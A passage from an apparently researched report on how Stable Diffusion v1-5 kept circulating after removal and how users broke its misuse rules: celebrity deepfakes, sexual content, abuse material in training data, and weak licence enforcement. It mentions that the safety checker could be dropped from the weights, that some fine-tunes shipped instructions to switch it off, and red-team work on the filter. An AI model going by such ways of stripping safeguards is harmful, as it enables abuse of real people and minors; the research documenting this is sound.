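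Stability AI said that it "did not release or maintain" v1-5 and that it had put robust safeguards into later models. The first claim is true, and is consistent with the High Court's later finding that the company had not published v1-1 to v1-4 either. But in October 2022, when v1-5 was new, Stability AI had called the model its own intellectual property.

Runway removed v1-5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code it no longer actively maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway about the model days earlier. The timing suggests that his questions at least hastened the decision, but Runway did not say so. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model.

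The removal had little effect on availability. Civitai, another site for sharing models, still offered v1-5 and told IEEE Spectrum that it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. An unaffiliated group had put up a mirror on Hugging Face by 7 September. The licence, which had helped Runway publish v1-5, also made the model hard to recall because it gave irrevocable permission to copy and distribute it. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help with Runway's missing page, another user recommended the mirror.

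That mirror had 3.77 million monthly downloads in an April 2025 Hugging Face listing and 2.36 million that November. By March 2026 it had 1.51 million, according to Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models that also shows 396,000 for v1-4 and 1.78 million for SDXL. A separate archive had another 163,000. According to the card copied in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, one of the archive's files is identical to the one Runway uploaded in 2022.

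## How far did users keep to the misuse rules?

Download figures for v1-5 and its copies do not show how people used the model. The first recorded misuse began before the public release, after someone leaked the weights on 4chan and users there made pornographic images of celebrities with them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to 17 August 2022 and relies on a single TechCrunch report. Whoever leaked the weights broke the early-access terms, but the 4chan users who downloaded them had not agreed to any terms.

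Reddit soon banned three forums where people shared sexual images made with the model. The Unstable Diffusion community continued on Discord and tried to fund its own model on Kickstarter, which suspended the campaign in December 2022 after it had raised about $56,000. Neither company had any control over files on people's own computers.

### Why the filter did not bind users

The safety checker was separate from the weights, so people could run the model or publish fine-tuned versions without it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) also confirmed in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the checker did not block violence or gore.

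Few developers of models meant for banned purposes kept the safety checker. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for uses that the sites' policies prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting different versions and copies separately. Most were adapters, small add-on files that alter how a larger model behaves. Of the 1,141 complete models, 45 came with the safety checker, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off. These developers were the least likely to want a filter, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tunes kept it.

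The checker also did badly when the researchers ran it on images from six of these models, flagging about 17% of attempts to produce harmful images. The best of four newer safety tools detected 96%. But many of the test prompts concerned violence, drugs and other subjects that the checker's developers never designed it to catch.

### What people shared on Civitai

Much of the evidence about fine-tunes comes from Civitai, which opened in November 2022. Its founder, Justin Maier, told the journalist Sharon Goldman that it began as a "passion project" for people building on Stable Diffusion (*I interviewed the founder of Civitai*).

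Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected the public records of 87,042 models and 2.74 million images posted on Civitai by mid-December 2023. Of the models, 13,516 (15.5%) carried Civitai's own label for imitating real people. A year later, Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 adapters that imitated real people, more than double the earlier number but about the same share (15.3%) of all adapters on the site.

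*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 of these models with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. One person had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Money was probably not the main motive for most uploaders, as tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Civitai also let users post paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated media.

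The targets were overwhelmingly women. Hawkins and his co-authors hand-labelled a separate set of 15,349 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open models. Of the 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% depicted women. In the earlier data, Wei and colleagues found that actresses were the most common targets, followed by models, and that many others were singers, influencers and streamers. Politicians accounted for only 841 images, under 2% of those examined. Some targets were barely famous. One woman on the "Celebrity" list had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

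The card listed impersonating individuals without their consent as misuse, and Hawkins and colleagues saw no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Most of these models therefore seem to go against the card. It is less clear whether they breached the licence, because it has no general ban on impersonation. Wei's group acknowledged that a satirical picture of a politician might be harmless.

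About 10% of the posted images made with models of actresses had a sexual label. This may undercount the sexual images users made, because Civitai banned people from displaying such images of real people. In the "Celebrity" set, 14.5% of models were tagged "sexy", and some developers described their models as trained on explicit pictures.

### Sexual images and other misuses

Sexual content on Civitai grew quickly. In a dataset of more than 40 million images, Wagner and Cetinic found that the share rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That category includes fairly mild material as well as pornography. *Civiverse* (Palmini et al., 2024) also found a predominant preference for explicit content in six million prompts.

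Most of this material is weak evidence of misuse. An adult who made an explicit picture of a fictional adult and showed it to willing viewers did not necessarily violate the model card or the licence. Counting sexual models is also a poor way to measure sexual images, since 88% of the explicit images in Wei's data came from models not labelled explicit.

About 76% of the models that Wang and colleagues identified advertised sexual content, 38% advertised copyrighted characters or other intellectual property, and some advertised both. Far fewer advertised the card's other misuses. Only 4% offered violence, 20 models offered political misinformation and one offered hateful or extremist material. These low counts do not show that such images were rare, because someone who wants a misleading news picture may not need a special model.

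### How much of this came from v1?

None of these studies gives an exact share for v1. In the hand-labelled set, 7.3% of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants imitated real people, but that figure combines v1 with its successors. Among Flux variants the share was 29%, so many of the people who wanted to make deepfakes were using newer models.

Wagner and Cetinic's list of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025 shows v1's importance most clearly. At least 21 were for v1-5, which was then more than two years old. Several were explicit, but others improved hands, added detail or imitated Chinese ink painting. By May 2026, about 22% of the models in Wang's collection that named their base used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, and a newer family derived from SDXL had overtaken them. People kept building on v1 for years, for both ordinary and abusive purposes, but v1 can't account for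 all the abuse in these counts.

### Child sexual abuse material

The strongest evidence of serious misuse concerns the licence's ban on exploiting or harming minors. In June 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory and two researchers from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, published *Generative ML and CSAM*. Thorn had sampled files shared in online communities devoted to child sexual abuse. Less than 1% were photorealistic computer-generated images, but the number had been growing since August 2022, the month of v1's release. The timing is consistent with a link to open models but does not prove one.

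Thiel then examined the data behind the model. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published that December, reported 3,226 suspected items of CSAM in LAION-5B. He started with links that LAION's classifier rated as very likely to be unsafe, then compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and used other detection tools to find more. Outside organisations validated 1,008 items. The true number was probably higher, since he checked only part of the index and many links no longer worked.

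This finding is directly relevant to v1, but the audit does not show how many of the suspected images the developers used in training. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) explains that a model may reproduce abusive content from its training data, but that some models can also produce abuse material without such images by combining concepts they learned separately. Mostaque had given this risk as his reason for filtering version 2.0.

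LAION withdrew the dataset, cleaned it and released it again, but this did not change the copies of v1 that people already had. Thiel recommended that, where possible, distributors stop offering models based on v1-5 that had no added safeguards. Runway removed its own copy eight months later.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, reported on one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under UK law. The images may include many from v1 or its fine-tunes, but the counts do not show which model made each one. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, compared with 13 the year before. That increase reflects newer technology, since v1 produces still images.

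Studies of model-sharing sites report mixed findings. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai meant for photorealistic images of minors. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten a month. But Wagner and Cetinic found terms that usually refer to sexualised minors in the training captions of about 5.6% of the popular Civitai models whose captions they could read. Many of those captions came from automatic taggers trained on an anime site, so drawn characters may explain much of the difference between the two findings. Across the eight sites in Wang's study, a language model classified 1,105 models as offering sexual content involving minors. These figures cover open models generally, not just Stable Diffusion v1.

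### Did anyone enforce the licence?

There is no well-known case of v1's copyright owners suing someone for a forbidden use. To do so, they would have to find the user, prove what that person had made and show that it was made with v1. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) asked whether developers who adopted such licences wanted to fight abuse or just to avoid feeling bad about enabling it.

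McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues support licences that limit how a model may be used, and run a tool that helps developers write them. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), they found that 12.1% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had such licences, but wrote that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". Software can often detect that a program uses a particular model, but it is much harder to detect that someone is using the model to harass a colleague.

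The duty to pass on the licence's use limits is easier to check. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 320,065 links between models and their fine-tunes on Hugging Face and found that the licence label changed in only 15%. When it did change, developers usually moved to looser terms, and v1's licence was among those they tended to drop.

A label alone does not satisfy the licence, and users probably followed the card's requests less closely than the licence. In one study of all kinds of models, a fine-tune's card was on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggested automatic generation. The study did not check specifically for misuse sections.

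Developers mostly dropped the limits when they built models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a model had a machine-learning licence (a category that includes OpenRAIL), only 0.4% of the links to projects kept that type of licence. The same team's *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) put the figure at 4.2% in a different sample. The team warned rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement".

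These low figures do not mean that nearly every project broke the licence. The studies compared licence labels, and developers may put their own code under a looser licence as long as they preserve the model's terms. A project whose code just downloads v1 from Hugging Face to the user's computer may not be distributing the model at all. Still, users of such projects could easily never learn that the limits exist, which defeats much of the limits' purpose.

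### What platforms and governments did instead

Hosting sites had more practical power than the licensors because they could delete a model without going to court. Civitai's early rules allowed models that could produce sexual images of real people, though they banned the images themselves from the site. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) cites a 404 Media investigation that found Civitai had been slow to remove models of nude celebrities.

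Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, which removed the largest public source of these models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. According to Wagner and Cetinic, the company's announcement focused more on legal compliance than on ethics.

The ban did not remove the copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that people had uploaded many of the banned models to Hugging Face. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 in their Hugging Face sample. They thought models of people who had not consented probably violated Hugging Face's policy, which bans content published without the consent of the people it represents. But 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. This uncertainty matters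 because Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations.

An archive site made removal even less effective. Wang and colleagues found 997 models on the archive, 12% of those they identified there, that Civitai had taken down but people could still obtain. Copying to the archive surged on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. The researchers recommend that sites share digital fingerprints of banned models, so that a model removed from one site does not reappear on another.

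Legislators focused on the images and the services that make them. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Both laws cover conduct that the card and licence had tried to discourage, and public authorities enforce them. It is too early to judge the effect of the EU ban, and a ban on apps will do less to stop someone running an altered model at home.

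### Was most use lawful?

Defenders of the release can accept all of this and still argue that most people used the model lawfully. The hand-labelled Stable Diffusion variants offer some support for this, because few imitated real people and only 3.7% openly advertised sexual content. Defenders can also argue, as Khurana did, that the person who makes an abusive image is responsible for it.

Wei and colleagues used an automated tool to score how explicit prompts were, from 0 to 1 (most explicit). About 1.5 million prompts from Civitai averaged 0.286, while a similar number from Stable Diffusion's Discord server averaged 0.005. This is further evidence that Civitai's users are a poor guide to everyone who used the model. But the Discord score is low partly because people chose to make explicit images elsewhere. They knew that others on Discord could see their prompts, and Mostaque had told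 anyone who wanted explicit images to make them on their own hardware.

One can blame the abuser and still think that the developers should have removed more sexual images before training, as Stability AI did for version 2.0. The developers had foreseen the main misuses, which they listed in the model card, and they chose a form of release that left them almost no way to intervene.

Nobody can calculate the share of use that broke the rules, because nobody knows how many images people made on their own computers or what those images showed. Public counts miss private abuse, and also the landscapes, game characters and birthday cards that people made but never posted. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the sites' data could not show how many nonconsensual intimate images people had made. One download of a model might lead to no images or to thousands.
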